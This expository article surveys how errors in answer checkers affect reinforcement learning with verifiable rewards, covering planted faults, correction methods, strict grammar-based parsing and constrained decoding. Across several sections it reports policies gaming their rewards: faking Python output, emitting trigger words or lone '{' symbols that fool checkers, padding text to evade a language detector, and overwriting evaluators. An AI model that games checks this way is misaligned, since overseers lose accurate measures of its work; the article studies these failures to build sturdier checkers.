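*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computation makes up for errors in the reward. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, injected random errors into the reward, and varied the number of responses per problem. Runs with these errors remained less accurate than runs without them, even with substantially more computation.

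Many training recipes also include a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the model it started from. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with this penalty, random checker errors lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. The errors weaken the reward's influence but not the penalty's, so the two balance at a lower accuracy.

Their formula implies that this loss depends heavily on the penalty's weight. Suppose a policy starts at 20% accuracy, and the checker's two error rates are both 20%. With a weight of 0.5, accuracy settles at about 76%, compared with nearly 100% under a perfect checker. With a weight of 0.04, it reaches nearly 100% with either checker. The theorem is sound, but it can't explain a large loss by itself when the penalty is light.

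Losses in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs had a fixed length and omitted GRPO's usual clipping. In a short test, restoring the clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so the setup probably accounts for part of the losses.

### Why J fails when a policy can trigger the error

Using J assumes that every wrong response is equally likely to earn a reward. Suppose instead that 4% of wrong responses contain a phrase that the checker always rewards, and that it makes no other mistakes. The false positive rate is then 4% and J is 0.96, a high score. But a wrong response with the phrase always earns as much as a correct one. If training makes the phrase more common, the false positive rate rises and J soon falls below the value measured at the start.

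Training can also go worse than J predicts. If a checker accepts every correct answer, J equals 1 − FPR and can't be negative. In Rad and colleagues' model, such a checker could at worst stop the policy from improving. But Egashira and colleagues built one that made a policy lose almost all its ability by rewarding a habit that led to wrong answers.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes how reward can rise while correctness falls. Let s be the share of responses the checker accepts, and w the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The policy is correct s × (1 − w) of the time. If s rises from 50% to 60% while w rises from 10% to 30%, average reward rises 10 points, but correctness falls from 45% to 42%.

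The same paper derives a condition for w to grow, which has two parts. The first is never negative and gets larger as accepted errors become more common, because they then contribute more to the next update. The second can be negative, depending on whether the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favour accepted errors. Growth in w can therefore reinforce itself, but it can also stop or reverse.

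### Faults planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors by adding faults to an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and put the result in a box. Because a program can compute the exact answer, the researchers could track both the reward the policy received and the oracle reward, which is what a perfect checker would give.

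They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used four responses to each of 64 new problems. They then tested every model on 500 further problems, with 16 responses to each. The table shows the share of correct responses in this test. The `\[` in two of the rows is a LaTeX command that starts a displayed formula.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
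|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rewards half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers if the response contains `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers if the response lacks `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rewards answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
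| Rewards any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting `\[` only delayed learning, even though `\[` was the most common formatting pattern in runs with a perfect checker. The policies stopped writing it, then improved almost as much as they would have otherwise. Of the planted faults, this one most resembles an ordinary parsing error.

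When the checker rewarded near misses, accuracy plateaued. By about step 50, the false positive rate was close to 100%, so nearly every response in a group received a reward of 1 and the policy had little to learn from. The models kept the accuracy they had gained, possibly because approximate arithmetic is a step towards exact arithmetic.

The two trigger words led to different behavior. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" began with the word and then usually reasoned correctly. Their accuracy stopped improving, but at least one of Qwen's 16 attempts was still correct on 90.0% of the problems, compared with 91.0% after training with the perfect checker. Policies rewarded for "python" wrote fake code and made up its output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one gave −33.054.

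The pattern held across three random seeds and for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was an exception. It never wrote "python", so that fault had no effect on it, and near misses made it collapse at every tolerance tested except the smallest, one part in ten thousand, where it reached a plateau.

The checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 in Xin's audit used the same tolerance, so a setting from real code can be loose enough to stall training. However, this task made the fault unusually easy to exploit, because a decimal sum can be slightly wrong in many ways. The same check would reject any wrong whole number below 10,000.

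Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of near misses that the checker rewarded, so that it accepted only those that were too high or only those that were too low. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because one-sided errors push the policy consistently towards overestimates or underestimates. A developer who chose the checker with the lower initial error rate would have picked the more harmful one.

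### Which triggers spread

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. It is the average advantage, under the oracle reward, of the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1 / |Sₜ|) × Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the responses yᵢ in Sₜ,

where Sₜ is the set of responses containing trigger t and A* is the advantage a perfect checker would produce. In the group of eight with two correct responses, a phrase that appears in both correct responses and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) / 3 ≈ +0.96. If it appears only in wrong responses, the figure is −0.58.

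The other factor is how often the policy uses the trigger before training. The researchers collected three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses and trained a separate model on each of about 60. Four of them show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Used the phrase in correct addition steps |
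| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Used the phrase more as it learned the task |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeated the prompt instead of answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solved the problems without the phrase |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more frequent one caused a collapse. A less frequent phrase that tends to accompany wrong answers can disappear before it spreads, because correct answers also earn the full reward. Phrases that accompany correct answers can spread even if they start out rare, since training on the task makes them more common anyway.

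The experiment didn't include any phrase below 5%, and many parser bugs probably have rarer triggers. The experiment also used the oracle reward to calculate the conditional advantage. With a real checker, a developer would have to estimate that advantage by having someone judge a sample of responses.

An unreliable trigger did less damage. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only 80% of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they ignored it. Gupta and Joshi attribute the second result to a low conditional advantage, but that advantage doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that correct answers always earned a reward, while the trigger did so only half the time.

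Some triggers were hard for the policy to meet, even when meeting them always earned a reward. Egashira and colleagues rewarded any response whose length fell within a certain range, and in most cases this only delayed learning. Ranges around 300, close to the average length the policy reached under a perfect checker, did more harm.

Using the perfect checker on every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning, so both checkers rewarded it.

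These faults are artificial stand-ins for parsing errors. The trigger words imitate a weakness of language-model judges, which a single token can sometimes fool, but no ordinary answer extractor rewards "python". A closer equivalent to a parsing error would be the rule that accepts any box matching the gold answer, with a response containing many boxed numbers as the trigger. Egashira and colleagues didn't test this rule, but their results suggest that its effect would depend on how often the policy already boxes several numbers and whether those responses tend to be right.

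### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a checker's error rates, some arithmetic can cancel the average effect of random errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. The first is a backward correction, which in its standard form replaces each reward r with

(r − FPR) / J.

Suppose the false positive rate is 10% and the false negative rate is 30%, so J = 0.6. The correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.5 and a reward of 0 to about −0.17. A correct response then earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 ≈ 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 ≈ 0, as they would under a perfect checker. Individual rewards are still wrong, and as J approaches zero the corrected values become so large that training gets very noisy.

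The correction has to come after GRPO has normalised the rewards, because normalising would cancel it.

Cai and colleagues' forward correction instead reweights the terms of the update, and requires only the false negative rate. They estimate this rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. When the planted false negatives depended on format, the corrected run scored 31.2 and the uncorrected one 20.4. With real checkers, the gain over a rule-based reward was between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

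The arithmetic assumes that an error is equally likely on every correct response, and equally likely on every wrong one. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction where this was false. They replaced half the gold answers in a mathematics dataset with wrong answers from a model, so the checker consistently rewarded the same mistake on a given question. The correction did about as well as plain GRPO on the same data, and more than 3 points worse on MATH-500 than plain GRPO with clean data. Gupta and Joshi note that it failed even with the true error rates.

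Error rates can also differ between groups of responses. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) examines this for Japanese, English and Chinese. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of correct English answers and 45% of correct Japanese ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 25%, and a correction based on that figure is too strong for English and too weak for Japanese. Error rates could also differ by format if an extractor handles boxed answers well and answers in plain sentences badly.

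### Is a strict checker safer?

In Egashira and colleagues' table, models scored at least 80% when the checker's fault was rejecting correct answers, but at most 70% when it systematically rewarded wrong ones. This supports strict parsing when a more lenient rule would make mistakes that a policy can learn to cause.

The researchers also tested an extreme case of false negatives, using a checker that rejected every response in English. Nearly all correct answers failed at first, so J was close to zero, where the theory for random errors predicts almost no learning. The models still learned, after a longer delay, because the few correct responses that passed taught them to avoid the error.

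But the models learned odd habits. Qwen began answering in Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses, so it passed the checker without changing language. Evidently a strict rule can have loopholes too, though here the answer still had to be correct to earn a reward.

False negatives can also lower final accuracy when training stops at a fixed point. OLMo ended 13.5 points below the perfect-checker run when the checker rejected half its correct answers at random, and 8.9 points below when the checker required `\[`. *TinyV* (2025) found that naturally occurring false negatives from a rule-based mathematics checker can have the same effect. If a checker rejects every answer of a certain kind, such as all answers to problems about sets, the policy gets no useful signal on those problems and can't learn to avoid the rejections.

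A stricter extractor can have a lower J. Suppose a strict extractor has a false negative rate of 14% and no false positives, while a lenient one has a false negative rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 8%. J is 0.86 for the strict extractor and 0.90 for the lenient one. The policy should learn faster with the lenient extractor if the errors are random, but the strict one is the better choice if the policy can learn to trigger the false positives. Gupta and Joshi list this as an open disagreement, in which some researchers recommend prioritizing precision (the share of rewarded responses that are correct) and others recommend a high J.

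*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that when a checker's rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not, rewarding the outputs it accepts reinforces shortcuts that pass incomplete checks. Weak test suites are checkers of this kind. Strict mathematics extractors are nearly the opposite, since their acceptances are almost always right but many of their rejections are wrong.

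### A broad survey with a narrow base

In an October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that a policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it can't exploit either gradually reduce accuracy or have little effect, as with Zhang's leaky tests.

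This reconciles several results that look contradictory. One study in the survey flipped rewards at random and concludes that an imperfect checker is good enough. Zhu and Kang consistently rewarded mistakes that the model already tended to make, and they conclude that noisy data is destructive.

The evidence comes from a small range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. The policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results are based on a single random seed. Gupta and Joshi also found audits of checkers for agents, but no training studies.

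There is even less evidence about parsing in particular. Gupta and Joshi tabulate the training outcomes of 16 studies. Among the natural failures, policies learned to exploit language-model judges, models that score reasoning steps, a logic checker that tests only the predicted labels, and evaluators that the policy could overwrite. None learned to exploit a mathematics answer extractor's misreadings. This may be because such errors are hard to exploit or because nobody has looked carefully.

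A developer could easily miss a checker's error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the training record isn't enough to determine whether a checker is accepting wrong answers, even if the record includes every response, reward and update. The proof considers two cases with the same responses and rewards, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. The two records are identical, so no program can tell the cases apart from the record alone. To find out, someone has to judge a sample of the accepted responses independently of the checker.

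## How can a checker be strict without losing correct answers?

A checker can be strict about where an answer appears and what notation it uses, while treating different written forms of the same value as equal. It accepts one answer, in one place, in a declared notation, and then compares values instead of strings, so that 0.5 matches 1/2. The strict parsing follows the 2012 patch to Postel's principle, under which programmers should be definite about what they accept. Comparing values doesn't undo this strictness, because the checker has already established which number the policy wrote.

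### A grammar for single numbers

A grammar for boxed whole numbers needs only a few more rules to cover decimals and fractions:

```
response = prose, box, prose
box      = "\boxed{", spaces, value, spaces, "}"
value    = an optional minus sign, then an integer, decimal or fraction
integer  = one or more digits
decimal  = integer, ".", integer
fraction = integer, "/", divisor
           or "\frac{", integer, "}{", divisor, "}"
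divisor  = an integer with at least one digit other than 0
spaces   = any number of spaces, or none
prose    = any text that does not contain "\boxed{"
```

The checker turns every valid answer into a numerator and a denominator. It reads 18 as 18/1, 0.5 as 5/10, and `\frac{1}{2}` as 1/2. Two answers n₁/d₁ and n₂/d₂ are equal if

n₁ × d₂ = n₂ × d₁.

A checker can compare 0.5 with 1/2 by writing 0.5 as 5/10 and cross-multiplying, since 5 × 2 and 10 × 1 both equal 10. This arithmetic is exact, so the checker needs no tolerance. It rejects 10,001 when the gold answer is 10,000, and 0.333 when the gold answer is 1/3. If a problem allows rounding, its author can record the permitted number of decimal places with the gold answer.

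With a gold answer of 18, the stallholder's response and some variants of it come out like this:

| End of the response | What the checker reads | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "\boxed{18} dollars a day, or \boxed{126} a week" | Two boxes | No valid answer | 0 |
| "\boxed{18} dollars a day, or 126 a week" | 18/1 | Correct | 1 |
| "\boxed{\frac{36}{2}} dollars a day" | 36/2 | Correct | 1 |
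| "\boxed{18.00} dollars a day" | 1800/100 | Correct | 1 |
| "\boxed{126} a week, or 18 dollars a day" | 126/1 | Wrong | 0 |
| "\boxed{18 dollars} a day" | Letters in the box | No valid answer | 0 |
| "She earns 18 dollars a day" | No box | No valid answer | 0 |

The response with two boxes still gets no reward, but the policy can easily avoid this by leaving the weekly figure unboxed, as in the second row. Egashira and colleagues found that rejections a policy can learn to avoid mostly just delay training.

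A designer who thinks "18 dollars" deserves a reward can widen the grammar for that problem to allow "dollars" after the number. This is safer than deleting all letters from the box, because "18 cents" remains invalid. Allowing a comma in "1,200" is harmless while every answer is a single number, but if the same grammar later has to cover lists, "1,200" could also mean 1 and 200. Sassaman and colleagues made this point about network messages, which can be clear or ambiguous depending on what else the protocol allows.

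The braces inside `\frac` contain only digits, so the grammar is regular and an ordinary regular expression can recognize it. Nested fractions and roots would make the grammar context-free, and the recognizer would then need a stack.

### Rules for the recognizer

A recognizer should match the whole field, from the opening brace to the closing one. If it searched the field for something that looks like an answer, it would find a number in `\boxed{18 or 126}`, and the direction of the search would determine which one. Multiple-choice answers have the same problem. Hugging Face warns that a search for the options A to D often picks up a stray letter elsewhere in the text, and an English sentence can easily begin with "A".

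The checker should also reject a response that gives two conflicting answers. Otherwise a policy could box both 18 and 126 and be rewarded if the checker happens to pick the right one. Repeating the same answer is less of a problem, and a slightly more generous checker could parse every box and accept the response if all the values are equal. Problems with several solutions need their own rule. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a paper on combining checkers, the gold answer is a list of four number pairs, and the model put each pair in its own box. A strict script rejected this, while Math-Verify accepted it. The boxes don't conflict, so the designer should either allow several boxes or tell the policy to put the whole list in one.

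A checker should also avoid silent repairs. If the designer wants to tolerate a full stop before the closing brace, the grammar should include an optional full stop there. This rule is worth adding, since Xin found that whitespace and punctuation caused most of one checker's rejections. The resulting code may behave exactly like a line that strips full stops, but a reviewer can see the rule and test its limits.

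The checker should distinguish "no verdict" from "wrong". It can return one of four outcomes (correct, wrong, no valid answer, or checker failure) with a reason, even if only "correct" earns a reward. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), a study of small models, reports two runs in which a Qwen model wrote its box command with a doubled backslash. The parser didn't recognise the command, so measured accuracy was close to zero although the model had solved most of the problems. A developer who saw only zeros could conclude that the model was bad at mathematics, but a count of unreadable answers would help them find the backslash.

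Checker crashes are harder to handle. Giving a response zero because the checker crashed punishes the policy for the checker's fault, and dropping the response from its group avoids that. But a dropped response has no effect on the policy, while a wrong one normally makes similar responses less likely, so a policy that can crash the checker can avoid being marked wrong. A developer who drops these responses should therefore track how often the checker crashes.

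A strict checker is only fair if the prompt states the format. *When Correct Isn't Usable* measured GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K at 0% with two of the prompts and 95.2% after a program optimised the prompt. The Math-Verify documentation recommends asking the model to box its answer and setting the extractor to look for the boxed answer first.

For code, the grader should receive test results through a channel that the tested program can't write to. To test `median`, for example, a grader outside the sandbox can send the list [1, 9, 2], read back the text "2", and do the comparison in its own process. If the program prints "all tests passed", the grader treats this as an invalid answer. If the program exits early, a result is missing. Only text reaches the grader, so the program can't pass it an object with its own comparison method. This works well for functions with simple inputs and outputs,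 but less well for test suites that inspect objects inside a large program, as many in SWE-bench do.

Gupta and Joshi list two studies of policies that could overwrite their evaluators. In one, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of its responses and solving 1.2% of the problems. In the other, the policy learned to cheat in only two of eight runs that used reinforcement learning alone. A policy that can overwrite its evaluator won't always learn to do so, but blocking its access usually takes less work than testing whether it will.

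### When equal values are not equal answers

Comparing answers by meaning can be too generous when the question is about form, as when a policy copies out the inequality it was asked to solve. Math-Verify partly guards against this by deliberately rejecting an inequality when the gold answer is an interval, though it accepts an interval when the gold answer is an inequality. This protection depends on how the dataset's gold answers are written, since it has no effect when the gold answer is itself an inequality. A developer can also switch it off with the `allow_set_relation_comp` option.

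A second asymmetry is that Math-Verify accepts the chain of equations "a + 2z = 2z + a = 101" when the gold answer is 101, but rejects 101 when the chain is the gold answer. Hugging Face explains that it is hard to tell whether an equation is the answer or the working that leads to it, so the function uses the gold answer as a guide and assumes that someone has already put it in a clean form. A developer who passes the gold answer and the model's answer in the wrong order will therefore get different verdicts on some problems without seeing an error.

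A designer can get a similar effect more openly by putting the required form in the grammar. The grammar can accept only intervals when the problem is to solve an inequality, and only a product of brackets when the problem is to factor an expression. An x² − 2x + 1 copied from the question then never reaches the comparison, which can stay symmetric and lenient. However, someone has to label each problem with the kind of answer it needs, and the developers of a general-purpose library can't expect users to do that.

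### Testing a checker before and during training

The first test is to run every gold answer through the checker as if the policy had written it. Any that it can't read show that either the grammar is too small or the gold answer needs cleaning. Rewritten answers then test the boundaries. For a gold answer of 1/2, the example grammar should give these outcomes:

| Answer in the box | Expected outcome | Likely cause if the test fails |
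|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.50, 2/4, `\frac{1}{2}` | Correct | The comparison is too strict |
| −1/2, 3/2, 2/1, 0.05 | Wrong | The comparison is too loose |
| 1/0, 1//2, "0.5 or 2", an empty box | No valid answer | The recognizer searches or repairs |

Xin's audit is a useful model for larger versions of this test. It ran each comparison in a separate process with a five-second limit, so that one crash couldn't affect the rest. It used one fixed version of the parsing software that Math-Verify depends on, because behaviour differs between versions. Xin describes deciding which notations each checker claims to handle as a judgement call, but a declared grammar settles this in advance. The audit ran entirely on ordinary processors, so a developer could repeat a similar test after every code change.

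Rewrites only cover variations that somebody has thought of. Running several checkers on the same responses is an easy way to find others, as it was for web servers. A person still has to read the disagreements, because the more generous checker is not always right. *Hybrid Reinforcement* compared two scripts, the Math-Verify library, and the language model o3 on the same answers. The strictest script failed on boxes and punctuation, but o3 gave credit for sets that were only partly correct. Checkers can also make the same mistake, as in a *TinyV* example where Math-Verify and another rule-based checker both rejected a correct answer.

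Developers can find shared errors like that one only by reading the rejected responses. TinyV used two language models to reread all the rejections and counted an answer as correct only if both models agreed. The researchers then read 200 of these answers themselves and found one mistake. The two models also found three problems whose gold answers were wrong. In a smaller project, a developer can read a random sample of rejections instead. If none of 300 is correct, the true share of correct answers among the rejections is probably below 1%.

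A developer should keep reading rejected responses during training, because the policy's way of writing changes. In the TinyV experiments, the share of training problems on which the checker had rejected at least one correct response reached 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for another. This count is cumulative and could only go up, so its rise doesn't establish the paper's suggestion that the models were exploring new answer formats, though they may have been. False negatives averaged about 20% of responses throughout training, which is better evidence that the problem persisted. Rejected responses can't include false positives, so the developer also has to read some of the responses that earned a reward.

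### How many correct answers go missing?

The main objection to strict checkers is that they reject correct answers. *TinyV* tested Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training software, on four generated responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. The checker rejected about 226,000 responses, and *TinyV* found that 87,000 of those (38.5%) were correct.

The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, but the paper's numbers also allow a rough estimate of the false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that the checker rejected. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million, and the checker rejected 226,000, so it accepted at most about 774,000. If those were all correct, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct responses, or about 10%. The rate would be somewhat higher if many responses had no box, because the 226,000 doesn't include them.

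That exclusion also means the strict rule about location didn't cause any of the 87,000 errors. All of those answers were in a box, and the checker rejected them at a later step. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the gold answer, followed by formatting, such as missing spaces, and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. A wider grammar and a better comparison could recover many of these answers without guessing which part of the response was the answer.

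Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model. They measured precision and also recall, the share of correct responses that a checker accepts. Precision was at least 0.99 in every case. Recall varied more:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
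| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The VERL checker mainly compares strings, while the other two parse the mathematics and compare values. The other two rejected a share of correct answers roughly half as large as VERL's, with almost the same precision. The checkers differ in other ways too, but this is good evidence that a checker can accept equivalent forms of an answer without rewarding many wrong answers.

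A small grammar suits problems with simple answers, but some of the remaining losses would be hard to fix with rules. One checker rejected 45° when the gold answer was π/4, although the question asked for an angle. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

A developer could therefore train only on problems whose answers are easy to check. TinyV compared training on 5,000 of these problems with training on 5,000 whose answers were hard to check, using the same rule-based checker for both. On a benchmark of hard-to-check answers, the two models tested scored 5.6 and 6.8 points lower when trained on the easy-to-check problems. On average across three ordinary benchmarks, one model scored lower and the other higher. The two sets of problems differed in more than their answers,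 so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that leaving out hard-to-check problems mostly reduces accuracy on problems of that kind.

### A second opinion on rejections

Another way to recover correct answers is to keep the strict checker and have a language model recheck the responses that the checker rejects. TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, does this. It receives the problem, the gold answer and the policy's answer, and outputs only "True" or "False". It added about 6% overhead to training. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 51.82% to 54.46% for a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.17% to 59.97% for one based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

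Most of these gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points came from one benchmark, which the researchers had built from problems with hard-to-check answers. The policies gained 10.0 and 6.4 points on that benchmark, but an average of 0.2 and 1.6 points on the other three. The researchers had also chosen training problems on which Prime Verifier was known to make mistakes. The method helps when answers are hard to check, but a developer with ordinary problems should expect smaller gains.

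Huang and colleagues used a similar arrangement but didn't train the second checker. Math-Verify checked each response first, and a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked the rejections. The policy averaged 57.3 over six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with Math-Verify alone. Training took 25.7% longer, probably in part because the reasoning model writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

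A second opinion can only turn zeros into ones, so it keeps every false positive of the first checker and may add its own. On the hardest of the four datasets, precision fell from 0.988 to 0.954, so wrong answers rose from about 1% to almost 5% of the rewarded responses. The policy didn't learn to exploit these false positives in this experiment.

Huang and colleagues replaced the second checker with a version they had trained for the task. The trained version had higher precision and recall on saved responses, but after about 450 training steps, the policy's reward jumped while its real accuracy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{", or with long stretches of meaningless text, which the trained checker accepted. The best result from this run before the collapse was 55.6, barely above the rule-based checker's.

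Accuracy on saved responses was therefore a poor guide to whether a checker was safe to use in training. Huang and colleagues then attacked various model-based checkers with 13 kinds of nonsense answer. One general-purpose model accepted up to 77.9% of the answers of one kind. The untrained checker from the successful run accepted 23.6% of answers that contained only an empty symbol, so the run may have succeeded only because the policy didn't find this weakness. Checkers that give a verdict without writing reasoning first were much harder to fool. One of them, xVerify-3B, stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout a training run. TinyV also gives only a verdict, but Huang and colleagues didn't test it.

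A grammar could help here as well. A recognizer that accepts only short expressions with balanced brackets could run before the model and reject both a lone "{" and a page of gibberish. Its grammar would have to be wider than the one for rewards, since its purpose is to let through unusual but well-formed answers. None of these studies tested this combination.

### Forcing the model to write valid answers

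A developer can prevent the policy from writing invalid answers instead of rejecting them afterward. In constrained generation, a program works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this can't make a correct final answer less likely, as long as the reasoning before it stays the same and the grammar includes that answer. If P(Y) is the normal probability of writing the correct answer Y, the constrained probability is

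P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where Z_t is the total probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at step t, and T is the number of steps. Each Z is at most 1, so the result is at least P(Y).

Suppose a model has opened its answer box and writes 18 with probability 0.8 and 126 otherwise. After 18, it closes the box with probability 0.625 and adds "dollars" with probability 0.375, so it gives a valid 18 with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the grammar forbids "dollars", the model has to close the box after 18, and the probability of a valid 18 rises to 0.8.

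The proof doesn't apply when the constraint also covers the reasoning, and in that case the constraint can lower accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested models with up to 3 billion parameters. Forcing the smaller ones to answer in JSON with no room for working raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a task about calendar entries, the model's output was always valid even without the constraint. Adding it lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%, mostly through wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A checker that tested only validity would have accepted these wrong answers.

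Researchers disagree about whether accuracy falls mainly because a model is asked for a format or because the format is enforced. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately in *The Format Tax*. Across six open models, asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average and enforcing lowered it by another 1.6. Verma found nearly the opposite with three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy only slightly and sometimes improved it, while enforcing the grammar lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The loss seems to depend so much on the model that developers have to measure it on the one they use. Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested lost almost nothing when asked for a format. But enforcing an XML grammar lowered the mathematics accuracy of one of those three by 59 points, because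 the model wrote placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

The studies agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the answer. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having models answer in ordinary text and then reformat the answer. Nguyen and colleagues let models reason freely and then enforced a grammar on a short answer field. On GSM8K, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 89.4% to 91.4% and Llama3-8B's from 74.7% to 77.8%. Part of that gain came from exact-match scoring, because the constraint turned answers like 28.00 into 28. A checker that compares values would have accepted both.

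Their results also show how much the grammar matters. When they asked Gemma2-9B for JSON without enforcing it, only 0.2% of its responses parsed and its accuracy was 0%. Enforcing JSON raised its accuracy to 86.7%. Many of the responses in the study that couldn't be parsed contained valid JSON inside a code block or after an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a grammar has to include every form the designer considers correct. The same applies to any strict checker, whether or not it constrains the model.

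The boxed-number grammar already allows any prose before the box, so it doesn't constrain the reasoning. Constraining only the contents of the box would affect just a few tokens, but it could still be slow. *When Correct Isn't Usable* reports that constrained generation on GSM8K took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as ordinary generation, and that a better prompt gave higher accuracy with almost no overhead.

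None of these studies used constrained generation while training a policy, where it raises further difficulties. The algorithm would have to calculate each update from the constrained probabilities, because the response was sampled from them. A policy that never has to close its own box correctly may not learn to do so, and could fail once the constraint is removed. And a model that reached no conclusion would still have to put a number in the box, replacing an honest "no valid answer" with a guess that is occasionally right.
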